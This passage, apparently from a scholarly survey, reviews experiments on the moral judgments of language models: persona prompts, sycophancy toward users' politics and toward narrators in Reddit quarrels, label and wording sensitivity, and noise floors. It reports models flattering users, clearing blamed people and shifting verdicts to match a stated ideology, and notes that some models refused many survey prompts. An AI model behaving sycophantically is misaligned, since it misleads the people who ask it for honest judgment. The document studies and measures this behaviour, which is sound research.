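Both rates depend on which facts the tester counts as relevant. Nearly everyone agrees that the day of the week does not matter in Ruth's case, but people disagree about whether it matters that the car belongs to her brother rather than a stranger. Some think we have special duties to our families, while a strict utilitarian thinks a family tie does not matter in itself. A tester who puts this pair in either group has taken a side. A relevant fact may also be too weak to reverse a verdict. If Ruth's brother will lose half a night's pay rather than all of it, she has done less harm but may still have acted wrongly, so a model that keeps its verdict has made no mistake.

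Haas and colleagues regard moral pluralism as one of the main problems in testing models used worldwide. Experts don't always agree with one another or follow their own instructions. Zhu and Lazar compared checklists for 100 dilemmas and found that those from 11 models together contained 5,748 items missing from the philosophers' checklists, while the philosophers' contained 2,542 items missing from the models'. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's own rule that items should be general. Rewriting these checklists raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. An AI model judged many of the comparisons, and a longer list isn't necessarily better. But the results suggest that much of a model's score can depend on who wrote the checklist and how.

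Brophy gives an example of a community that agreed on the wrong list of relevant facts. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, and a model trained on texts from before the American Civil War might condemn Huck. Testers from the same period might have listed Jim's legal owner as a relevant fact and marked down any model that ignored her. Two of Brophy's criteria conflict here. One is that a system's behaviour should fit widely accepted moral principles, and the other, which he describes as an aspiration, is that it should be able to criticise them.

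The reply may also be circular. If "relevant" means "what most people treat as relevant", then a high tracking rate shows only that the model agrees with most people, and sceptics already accept that a good mimic can do that.

The problem is less serious for the holding rate. Whatever people think about family duties, hardly anyone thinks the verdict should depend on the order of the sentences or the writer's politeness, so a model that often fails to hold its verdict fails by almost anyone's standard. The tracking rate is more open to dispute, but testers can restrict it to facts that people with very different moral views accept, such as that the brother released Ruth from her promise. On contested facts, they can check whether the model treats similar cases alike and acknowledges the disagreement. This is a weaker test, since a consistent bigot might pass it.

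### A standard that sceptics share

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, the *Nature* paper that May co-wrote, defines moral competence in a way that is very close to the functionalist's standard. The system's right answers must depend on the right facts, but the system does not have to feel anything or have anything to lose. The definition requires slightly more than two high rates, because Block's machine would have those too. But Block's machine is not a practical concern, so for any system that someone could build, high rates on varied and unfamiliar cases would be good evidence of competence in this sense.

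May doubts that current models are competent, and Zhu and Lazar think sceptics have underestimated them, but they don't disagree about what competence is. Zhu and Lazar say they accept the broader target that the sceptical research has set, and they argue that better experiments show models are closer to it than sceptics have thought. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about language models to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition. That is true of the dispute over Searle's room, but much of the dispute about moral competence is now about experimental results.

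Someone could think that a model responds to moral reasons and still agree with Véliz that it values nothing. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) observes that most writers argue about a particular mental capacity, and that Cappelen and Dever are unusual in defending nearly all of them at once. Véliz, and anyone persuaded by Searle, would take even perfect scores on both rates to show only how good the imitation was.

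## Experiments that tell the model who is speaking or asking

Researchers have run experiments that tell a model whom to speak as, and others that tell it who is asking. In the first kind, a tester might ask a chatbot about Ruth, who kept her brother's car after promising to return it, and tell it to answer first as a liberal and then as a conservative. If the two answers differ, the chatbot has only followed instructions. In the second kind, the chatbot gets no such instruction, but the asker mentions that he votes conservative. Only a change of verdict to suit the asker counts clearly against the model, because his politics have no bearing on what Ruth owed her brother.

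### Speaking as a liberal or a conservative

Simmons (2022, published 2023) asked in *Moral Mimicry* whether language models reproduce the moral leanings of American political groups when a prompt tells them to speak for one. The debate took the phrase "moral mimicry" from this paper. Simmons uses it to mean reproducing a social group's leanings, which differs from giving verdicts that ignore the moral reasons in a case.

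He relied on moral foundations theory, whose five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In 2009 the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly. A liberal might say that Ruth cost her brother a night's pay, while a conservative might say that she let her family down. A later replication found only part of this pattern, with smaller differences, and one study found that it did not replicate well in Black samples. Critics also dispute the number of foundations and whether they are stable across cultures.

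Simmons took 3,000 short descriptions of something a person did. He turned each into four prompts, 12,000 in all, by adding a line that began "As a liberal" or "As a conservative" and introduced the moral arguments for why the act was moral or immoral. Four models continued every prompt for up to about fifty words: OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model, two versions of GPT-3.5, and OPT-30B, a base model from Meta with 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

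He then counted moral words with three published dictionaries, which link words to the foundations. The smallest lists 324 word stems and the largest 3,270 words. For each continuation he calculated shares such as

share of care = care words ÷ words from all five foundations

One of the dictionaries gives each word a fractional score for every foundation, and for that one Simmons added up the scores instead of counting words. Suppose a model speaking as a liberal condemns Ruth with four listed words, two about care, one about fairness and one about loyalty, so its share of care is 50%. Speaking as a conservative, it uses one care word, one fairness word and two loyalty words, so its share of care is 25%. The effect of the political label is +25 percentage points for care and −25 for loyalty. He averaged these differences over all the descriptions.

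If models reproduce the pattern that Graham and his colleagues reported, the effect should be positive for care and fairness and negative for the other three foundations. Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries gave 60 average effects, of which 49 had the expected sign. The other 11 were smaller than one point. But the 60 results are not independent, because the five shares always add up to 100%, so a larger share for care leaves less for the others. Some effects were also small. With one dictionary, speaking as a liberal lowered the share of sanctity by only one or two points in each of five prompt wordings.

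Simmons's prompt also supplied the verdict. A model asked to explain why Ruth acted immorally cannot excuse her, so the experiment could not show whether a model would change its verdict. It measured the vocabulary models used to defend the one they were given. Yu and colleagues describe moral mimicry as adapting justifications to the identity of the person writing the prompt, but Simmons's prompts gave the identity of the person making the argument and did not mention a user.

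The experiment therefore shows that the model is good at simulation. A speechwriter who has worked for both American parties could do the same thing, and probably better. We would not conclude that she lacks moral understanding, since she has to know which considerations matter to each audience. We would doubt her understanding only if she could not say what she thought of a case when nobody had hired her. The same is true of a model, even if a chatbot is always playing some character, as the role-play view holds.

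Next-token prediction explains this result well. "As a conservative" indicates who is speaking, just as "Straight talk:" did in the example of the two forums, and OPT-30B showed the pattern without any post-training. The effects were weaker in the GPT-3 models than in the OPT models, although OpenAI had trained most of the GPT-3 models further on example answers. GPT-3.5 had the strongest effects overall. It had more post-training, but it had also been trained on computer code, so the comparison cannot show which of these made the difference.

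Simmons also tested whether larger models have more of this skill, scoring each model by the sum of its effects in the expected direction. Among five OPT models, from 350 million to 30 billion parameters, the correlation between size and score was 0.69. With so few models, that could easily be chance, and OPT-13B had weaker effects for care and fairness than a model half its size. Among the four GPT-3 models, the correlation was 0.23. Adding the two GPT-3.5 models raised it to 0.84, but those were the same size as the largest GPT-3 model, so something other than size must have contributed.

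He recruited no liberals or conservatives and relied on published findings about them. He did compare one GPT-3.5 model with people in general. When a case clearly concerned a single foundation, the model used more words associated with that foundation, as a person would. But across 170 everyday situations that several people had judged in writing, the model's mix of foundations was generally further from the human average than an individual person's. This comparison slightly favored the individuals, because each person's own words were included in the average.

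### Personas that do not hold steady

A persona prompt can change what a model does as well as its vocabulary. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 30 questions score how much weight a person gives each moral foundation, such as harm or loyalty. Prompts could make a model answer like a typical member of a political group, or put most weight on one foundation. When asked to donate, models prompted to prioritise harm gave 39% less than models prompted to prioritise loyalty. This shows that a prompt's effect can carry over from a questionnaire to a different task, though we might have expected the first group to give more.

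Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) later compared such personas with real people in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*. They compared existing human data with the answers a model gives with no persona, when told to represent an ideology, and when told to answer as an invented person with particular demographic traits. Separating these conditions is useful because a model might portray conservatives well when given the label but badly when given only an age, a home town and an occupation.

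Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, gave open models political personas and had them fill in the same questionnaire repeatedly. The answers varied a great deal between repetitions and correlated only weakly with those of the people the personas were meant to represent. The conservative personas matched worst. Simmons could not have seen this variation, because he took one continuation per prompt and had the models always choose the most probable token. His averages over thousands of descriptions could also show a steady difference between the labels even if a model's answer to any one question changed from run to run.

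Münker blames the alignment process, meaning post-training that shapes a model's values. This is plausible, because training a model to be one kind of assistant could make it worse at imitating anyone else. It also fits Simmons's finding that a base model could take on both political voices. Confirming it would require giving the same questionnaire to base models and to the assistants made from them. Whatever the cause, Münker's result counts against the view, held by some sceptics, that models can imitate anyone. A model whose conservative answers change on every attempt imitates conservatives poorly, though this does not show that it understands morality.

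### When the user states a political view

Simmons contrasted his experiment with a 2022 study in which Ethan Perez and his colleagues found that chat models tended to repeat users' political views back to them, and that models with more than about ten billion parameters did so more often. In their test, an invented user introduces himself and asks a question with two possible answers. One user, Mark, is a researcher who thinks that work on interpreting AI models is important. He asks whether most of this work is on the wrong track. If the model says no, it has agreed with Mark. Other questions concern politics and philosophy.

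In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and others reported that commercial assistants widely behaved like this, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. They also found that both people and the models developers use to predict people's preferences often preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user to a correct one. Researchers have since tended to blame the behaviour on training for approval.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word "sycophancy" to ancient Greece and say it implies more than agreement: calculated insincerity for personal gain. A human sycophant hides his own opinion. If a model has no settled view of Ruth, it has no opinion to hide, and "sycophancy" can only mean that its verdict follows the asker's. That narrower sense is enough for testing whether the verdict depends on moral reasons.

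Newer models still shift towards the user's politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,700 short user biographies that varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education. They put each biography before questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia, on topics such as abortion, gun control and immigration. All eight models with enough usable answers gave more liberal answers to users who said they were liberal, and more conservative answers to users who said they were conservative, than to users who said nothing about themselves. Models answered on a five-point scale, so the largest possible gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives was four points. The gap was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B.

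Ideology accounted for 10% to 37% of the variation in each model's answers that the other factors left unexplained. No other trait, including race, gender, age and education, accounted for more than 2%. A model that was predicting what such a person would say should have used the other traits too, because they go together with political opinions in human writing. The models were therefore more likely agreeing with a view the user had declared. But post-training might also have taught them not to guess people's politics from their race or gender.

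Part of the gap may also come from the design, because a model could take a biography followed by a survey question as a request to answer for that person. That would make the experiment more like Simmons's. Refusals also complicate the comparison. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined to answer 17.9% of these prompts on the first attempt. A Google model, which failed to answer conservative users more often than liberal ones, gave usable answers to only 59% even after retries, so the researchers left it out of this part of the analysis.

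A defender of the models could say that a user's opinion is evidence. If a thoughtful person tells us she thinks Ruth did nothing wrong, perhaps we should become a little less sure that Ruth acted wrongly. This might justify a small shift in a model's answer, but the user's political party is much weaker evidence than a considered opinion about the case. In 2026, Katherine Atwell and others tested this defence using Bayes' rule, the rule for how far evidence should change a belief, and concluded that rational updating does not fully explain sycophancy.

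### Both sides of a quarrel

When people ask for advice about a quarrel, they tell their own side of the story and hope to hear that they were right. They seldom state an opinion that a chatbot could echo. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls a chatbot's flattery in such cases social sycophancy, and defines it as preserving a user's "face" too much. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the favourable image of ourselves that we try to maintain in front of others.

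Cheng and colleagues used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers say whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a group of visitors to a park had found no bins and left their bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The forum blamed them, because visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o cleared them and called their intention to clean up commendable. The researchers gave eight models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed. On average, the models cleared the writer in 42% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 18% to 65%.

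That comparison assumes that the forum was right. A later version of the benchmark, *ELEPHANT*, added a test that depends less on the forum. It takes posts whose writers the forum judged not at fault and automatically rewrites each one in the first person from the other side of the quarrel. Suppose Ruth's brother asks whether he was wrong to shout at her after losing a night's pay. In the rewritten post, Ruth asks whether she was wrong to keep the car. For each version, the model must answer "at fault" or "not at fault". If it answers "not at fault" both times, the pair counts as moral sycophancy. Eleven models did this in 48% of pairs on average.

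The experiment gives the sceptic a simple demonstration, since the same quarrel is judged twice and only the person asking is meant to change. However, a model can clear both narrators without taking anyone's side. A model that cleared 69% of narrators at random, whatever they did, would clear both members of a pair in 0.69 × 0.69 = 48% of cases. A model that said "not at fault" to everyone would clear both every time. These models would be terrible judges, but they would be lenient rather than sycophantic, and just as lenient to someone who asked about a stranger.

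Some models do answer like this. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the test on three small open models at each stage of their training. The finished version of one, Tülu 3, cleared both narrators in 99.7% of pairs, but it also cleared 99.4% of the posters the forum had blamed. The base models each gave almost every post the same label. One nearly always answered "at fault" and scored 0.1%, while another nearly always answered "not at fault" and scored 98.6%. Yang and colleagues point out that these scores reflect a preference for a label rather than a judgement about the quarrels.

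It would help to ask instead whether Ruth or her brother was more at fault. A model that always gives the same answer could not then appear to side with the narrator, and one that named the brother when Ruth asked and Ruth when the brother asked would clearly be taking the narrator's side. This would also solve a problem with the two labels. When a model judges that nobody did anything wrong, it can only answer "not at fault" both times, which looks like siding with each narrator.

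Longer answers can also be hard to classify. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) instructs the AI model that scores replies to distinguish sympathy from a judgment that the person is in the right. Suppose someone asks whether it would be wrong to cancel a trip. A reply that calls their disappointment understandable but says they should not cancel does not take their side. A friend might well say the same, and we would consider it kind rather than dishonest.

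### An audit of the flipped posts

A post rewritten to tell the other side of a quarrel may leave something out. If the rewrite omits Ruth's promise to return the car by six, a model that clears her has correctly judged the story it received. Wang (2026) checked for such omissions in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a project for a five-week AI safety course and so a less thorough source than a full paper. Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Excluding the unfaithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of moral sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but the rate remained substantial.

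The audit also compared two DeepSeek models. V3, which answers directly, cleared both narrators in 66% of pairs. R1, which writes out its reasoning first, cleared both in 49%. Writing out reasons may help a model notice what the narrator did to the other person, as we would expect if the model could already weigh the facts but didn't do so when answering directly. Or R1 may simply blame people more often. By the calculation above, a model that cleared narrators at random would clear both in 66% of pairs if it cleared 81% of narrators, and in 49% if it cleared 70%, so a fairly small difference in leniency could produce the whole improvement. Wang did find signs of real sycophancy by changing the prompt, especially where the model was already uncertain, and concluded that the two labels may hide several different kinds of behaviour.

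Researchers also usually question models through a programming interface, whereas most users type into a chat window. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) sampled 1,000 of the flipped pairs and 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, and compared the two routes within each model. Sycophancy differed between them, as the title indicates, so a rate measured through one route may not describe what people get through the other.

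### Compared with what people say

The forum voted on the original posts, not the rewrites, so we cannot use its votes to estimate how often people would clear both narrators. People who hear only one side of a quarrel may often sympathise with it too. For other kinds of flattery, Cheng and colleagues had a human baseline, because they scored people's replies to requests for advice in the same way as the models' replies. Models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies and people in 22%. Models accepted the assumptions behind a question in 90% of replies and people in 60%, so on this measure much of what models do is ordinary human behaviour.

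Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. The 49% is relative, so if people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60. The figure measures approval in general and does not show whether a model would also have approved of the other party.

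The paper includes three experiments with 2,405 participants. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were less willing to take responsibility for their part in a quarrel and to make amends. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers prepared some of the material from four posts whose writers the forum had blamed and GPT-4o had cleared. They kept GPT-4o's replies as the sycophantic ones and had it write opposing replies that followed the forum's argument in GPT-4o's usual style. A difference between readers of the two versions would therefore come from the replies' content rather than their politeness. For someone in Ruth's position, the practical harm is the same whether the chatbot sided with her in particular or would have cleared anybody.

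### Which stage of training makes models agree

The usual explanation for all this is training on approval. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have often repeated it without checking earlier stages of training. The three models they studied (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) have between three and eight billion parameters, and the developers published a copy of each after every stage. The first three rows below give the percentage of replies that agreed with the opinion of a user like Mark, where 50% is neutral. The last three give the percentage that emotionally validated a user whom the forum had blamed, counting only coherent replies for the base models.

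| Measure and model | Base model | After example answers | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agrees with opinion: OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Agrees with opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Validates blamed user: SmolLM3 | 14.4 | 62.0 | 52.1 | 52.7 |
| Validates blamed user: OLMo 3 | 19.6 | 73.9 | 87.5 | 82.5 |
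| Validates blamed user: Tülu 3 | 18.0 | 58.9 | 51.1 | 52.7 |

The base models already agreed with the user's opinion about 72% of the time, so next-token prediction explains a good part of political sycophancy. When a document introduces Mark, gives his opinions and ends with a question and the word "Answer:", the next words could easily be Mark's. The base model may be predicting his answer, as Simmons's models predicted a conservative's, rather than trying to please him. In a finished chatbot, the format separates the person asking from the assistant answering, so this explanation no longer applies.

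Forum replies validated the blamed authors in only 6.7% of cases. The base models did so only slightly more often, as we would expect from systems that had learned to predict what people write. The rate rose to between 59% and 74% when developers trained the models on example answers. Training on preferences raised it further in one model and lowered it in the other two. Across the study's nine comparisons, which covered three kinds of sycophancy, training on preferences raised the score in four, by an average of 4.2 points.

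Training on example answers normally uses the same loss function as next-token prediction, applied to model replies instead of web pages. The model is still learning by imitation, but it is imitating a polite assistant instead of a forum. If the assistant in the examples tends to reassure people, the model will too, even when they have done something wrong. Yang and colleagues looked for this tendency in the training data. For each model, they found a direction in its internal activity that distinguished answers agreeing with the user from answers disagreeing, and measured how strongly each set of training texts activated it. Example answers and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all consisted of example answers.

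This evidence is weaker than the table, because the direction may partly track something simpler. When the researchers pushed a model hard along it, the model tended to answer "Agree" even when the user had disagreed with the statement. Training on approval may also still be part of the cause. In all three models, the replies that raters had preferred scored higher along this direction than the ones they had rejected, as we would expect from Sharma's findings. The table also shows that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by nearly 12 points in its last stage of training, which rewards answers whose correctness a program can check. This increase has no obvious explanation of either kind.

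Comparing the training stages is less informative about moral sycophancy in the strict sense, clearing both sides of a quarrel, because the base models gave no real verdicts to compare with. After training on example answers, SmolLM3 cleared both narrators in 71% of pairs and OLMo 3 in 81%. Training on preferences then lowered the rate to 47% in SmolLM3 but raised it to 88% in OLMo 3, so it doesn't seem to have a consistent effect here, at least in models of this size. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues could not trace the political shifts in the larger models they tested to any particular kind of training.

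Approval could also influence a model before the approval stage. Many of the example answers came from larger commercial models already trained on people's preferences. If those models had learned to flatter their raters, a small model could pick up the habit by predicting their replies, without any rater seeing its own replies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, since the companies do not publish how they trained the larger models.

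## Experiments that change the wording and keep the facts

Researchers who rewrote forum posts from the other side of a quarrel changed the narrator and sometimes lost facts. Other experiments keep the facts and change something that should make no moral difference, such as the labels on the options or the phrasing of the question. If a model excuses Ruth when the options are "(A)" and "(B)" but condemns her when they are "Case 1" and "Case 2", it can't have changed its verdict for a moral reason. But the tester still has to show that the labels caused the change.

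### Flip rates and noise floors

The flip rate is the share of cases in which a verdict changes after a tester alters the prompt. The noise floor is how often a verdict changes when she simply runs the same prompt again. She needs both numbers because a model picks its words partly by chance. Suppose a model condemns Ruth in 90% of runs and clears her in the other 10%. The chance that two runs of the same question disagree is

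2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

If a model condemns an act in 90% of runs, two runs with the same wording will give different verdicts 18% of the time on average (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). So if a tester rewords the question, compares one run of each version across many such cases, and finds a flip rate of 18%, she has no evidence that the rewording had an effect. If the new wording lowered the chance of condemnation to 70%, the expected flip rate would be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%, and about half of that would still be due to chance.

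A flip rate can also hide an effect. Suppose the model condemns Ruth in 60% of runs, so its noise floor is 48%. An edit that raises the condemnation rate to 90% would give a flip rate of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%, which is below the noise floor even though the model's behaviour has changed a great deal. So the tester also needs to check whether the verdicts move in one direction.

She could reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. But then a model that leans 51% towards condemning Ruth will condemn her every time, and an edit that moves it to 49% will look like a complete reversal.

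### Changing the labels

The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and others published in 2018, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In one case, the car can drive on and kill three elderly people who are crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. In 2024 Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models cases like this, labelling the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". He reported that most models' answers, like most people's, favoured saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

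Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, with 50,000 cases and got almost the same results. Then they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", and almost every preference reversed. When the model gave a valid answer, it nearly always chose (B).

This was puzzling, because a model that always chooses (B) should show no preferences if each kind of victim appears equally often under each label. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's program had distributed the victims unevenly. Among the cases that pitted a larger group against a smaller one, choosing Case 1 saved the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore save the larger group 75% of the time and appear to prefer saving more lives, while one that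 always answered "Case 2" would appear to prefer saving fewer. Choosing Case 1 also usually saved the pets, so the first model would seem to value pets over people. Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not stand.

They then balanced the cases and tried 16 versions of the prompt, for example swapping the order of the options or separating the sections with different symbols. Changing the labels alone altered 53% of Llama 2 7B's answers, 38% of Mistral 7B's, 36% of Llama 3 8B's and 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 1.3%.

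Oh and Demberg did not report how often an answer changed when they ran the same prompt twice, so we don't know how many answers change by chance alone. But replacing one separator with another changed only 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, including any that changed by chance, so we can estimate that chance accounts for at most 11%. The 20% that changed with the new labels is therefore probably not due to chance alone.

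The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was also more stable on some kinds of case than on others. For cases that differed in only one respect, Oh and Demberg compared the original prompt with an altered version under each pair of labels, and counted a flip unless all three answers agreed. Random answers would give a flip rate of 75%. The model flipped in 70% of the cases that pitted men against women and 59% of those that pitted fit people against unfit ones, but in only 22% of the cases about saving more lives and 16% of those about humans and pets. So its answers were most stable where most people would say there was a moral reason to choose, and close to random where they would say there was none.

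Oh and Demberg infer that these models cannot reason about moral dilemmas. This seems fair for the small models. Even when one option killed people and the other killed nobody, Llama 2 7B chose correctly only 51% of the time with "(A)" and "(B)" as labels, no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B got 94% of these easy cases right with those labels and 99% with the original ones. Its record on the dilemmas looks more like a weak preference that an unusual format can override than an inability to weigh lives. When the option labelled "Case 2" came before "Case 1", it was unreliable even in choosing between humans and pets. Oh and Demberg say that such changes would not sway people much. This is very likely true of labels, but they did not test any people.

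### Asking the same question both ways

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (*PNAS*, 2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people, which means that they usually favoured doing nothing over acting.

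A second study found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no" however the question was phrased, which people did not do at all. In an example from 404 Media, you are in an important meeting by phone and your roommate is having a serious problem. A typical model answers "no" when asked whether you leave the meeting to help, and "no" again when asked whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. The first answer advises you to stay on the call, and the second advises you to go and help. Either answer could come with sensible reasons, and someone who asked only one of the questions would not find out that the other wording produces the opposite advice.

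The models were GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Claude 3.5 from Anthropic, according to 404 Media. The study's preprint reports that GPT-4o was the exception and that the second study had 490 human participants. A third study used everyday dilemmas, and PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models again showed both biases strongly while the human participants did not.

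The model could have learned its bias towards inaction from human writing and exaggerated it, since people also tend to prefer inaction. That bias might be defensible in some of the dilemmas, because many philosophers think there is a real moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. The bias towards "no" cannot be defended, because it makes the model contradict itself. It is also not good evidence that the model is copying people. People did not show this bias, so a perfect imitator of human moral judgement would have given matching answers to the two questions about the roommate.

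To find the source of both biases, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1, including a pretrained model, a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. They conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots, which is part of post-training. A summary of the paper reports only "some evidence" for this. That caution is reasonable, because a comparison within one family of models cannot show that other companies' training has the same effect. If it does, one possible reason is that raters prefer cautious answers, and "no" often sounds cautious.

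The lean towards "no" also appears outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several older models for the human habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire says. Instead, the models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

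### Whether newer models still do this

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, followed up the finding by testing ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on twenty established dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Cheung and colleagues had also used several of these dilemmas.

Huang's method starts from two probabilities. Call p₁ the probability that the model backs a course of action when "yes" is the answer that backs it, and p₂ the probability that it backs the same course when "no" is. Then

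stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull = p₁ − p₂

Stance and pull both run from −1 to +1. Suppose a model says yes to leaving the meeting 20% of the time, and says no to staying 60% of the time. Its stance is 0.2 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.2, a mild preference for staying. Its pull is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, a stronger tendency to answer "no". A tester who asked only about leaving would conclude that the model strongly favours staying.

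The pull can have several causes. The model might avoid the word "yes" or prefer whichever option comes last. Huang separated these by swapping the order of the two words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an overall pull of −0.91, close to the maximum. Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. With a bias this large, the model's answer to a single yes/no question is almost no evidence of its view of the case.

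GPT-5.6 Luna looked much better on the same test, with a pull of only −0.08, which could easily be zero. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer, Luna without reasoning showed a pull of +0.42 towards whichever label meant the affirmative. It tended to affirm both that it approved of an act and that it opposed it. In the ordinary yes/no test, this may have cancelled out an aversion to the word "yes". Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. The newest models are therefore not uniformly better, and language models don't always lean towards "no", as some now lean towards the affirmative instead. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned at maximum length, but all 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias.

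Huang got more consistent results by avoiding yes/no questions. When models rated how acceptable each course was on a number scale, their stance on a dilemma, again measured from −1 to +1, varied by only about 0.10 to 0.21 across differently worded versions. The dilemmas were spread across the whole −1 to +1 range. Models also stated their decisions in their own words, and a separate model recorded which course they had chosen. These decisions agreed well with the ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. So the models had fairly stable opinions about the dilemmas, which the yes/no format distorted. This counts against the idea that a model's verdict depends only on the wording of the question. It doesn't show that the opinions depend on moral reasons, because a model could hold a stable opinion for a bad reason.

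### Telling the same story differently

Most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel tell it a story rather than offer it two labelled options, and the same story can be told in many ways. The largest test of whether the telling changes a model's moral judgment is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the forum that the sycophancy researchers also used. They chose posts from early 2025 to make it less likely that the models had seen them in training. A Google model rewrote each post in eleven ways. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all 100 preserved the central conflict.

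The rewrites fall into three groups. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Viewpoint edits retold the post in the first person without the forum's jargon, or in the third person with the poster called "the main person". Persuasive edits added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Four models then gave each version one of five verdicts: the poster was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or there was too little information.

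| Model | Surface edits | Change of viewpoint | Persuasive remarks | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits had no more effect than chance. This is nearly right, but their noise floor is a little too high. It is the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all give the same verdict, whereas the flip rate compares a single new run with the majority verdict of those three. Three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than one run has to differ from the majority. For a model that wavers between two verdicts, chance alone would produce a flip rate between a third and two thirds of this noise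 floor, or about 3% to 6% on average. The surface edits therefore probably had a small real effect. It is clearest for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate of 7.3% is above even the original noise floor. Still, an excess of a few points is much less than critics who call models brittle might have expected, and one of the edits deleted a sentence that may occasionally have mattered to the verdict.

The result also seems to hold for newer models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five leading models, including GPT-5.5, with and without reasoning before the answer. In both modes, every model gave consistent verdicts on paraphrased cases at least 90% of the time. The paper had predicted more sensitivity to paraphrase, based on older models. Changing demographic details had a larger effect, making three of the five models inconsistent in 20% to 30% of cases without reasoning.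 Reasoning substantially reduced this inconsistency.

The change of viewpoint is harder to interpret. The flip rate of 24.3% is far above the noise floor for every model, and the third-person versions flipped more often than the first-person ones, 27.3% against 21.3%. A sceptic can say that mimicry would produce this result, since a third-person account resembles a news story and a first-person one resembles a forum post. The verdicts did shift away from blaming one person and towards blaming everyone or no one.

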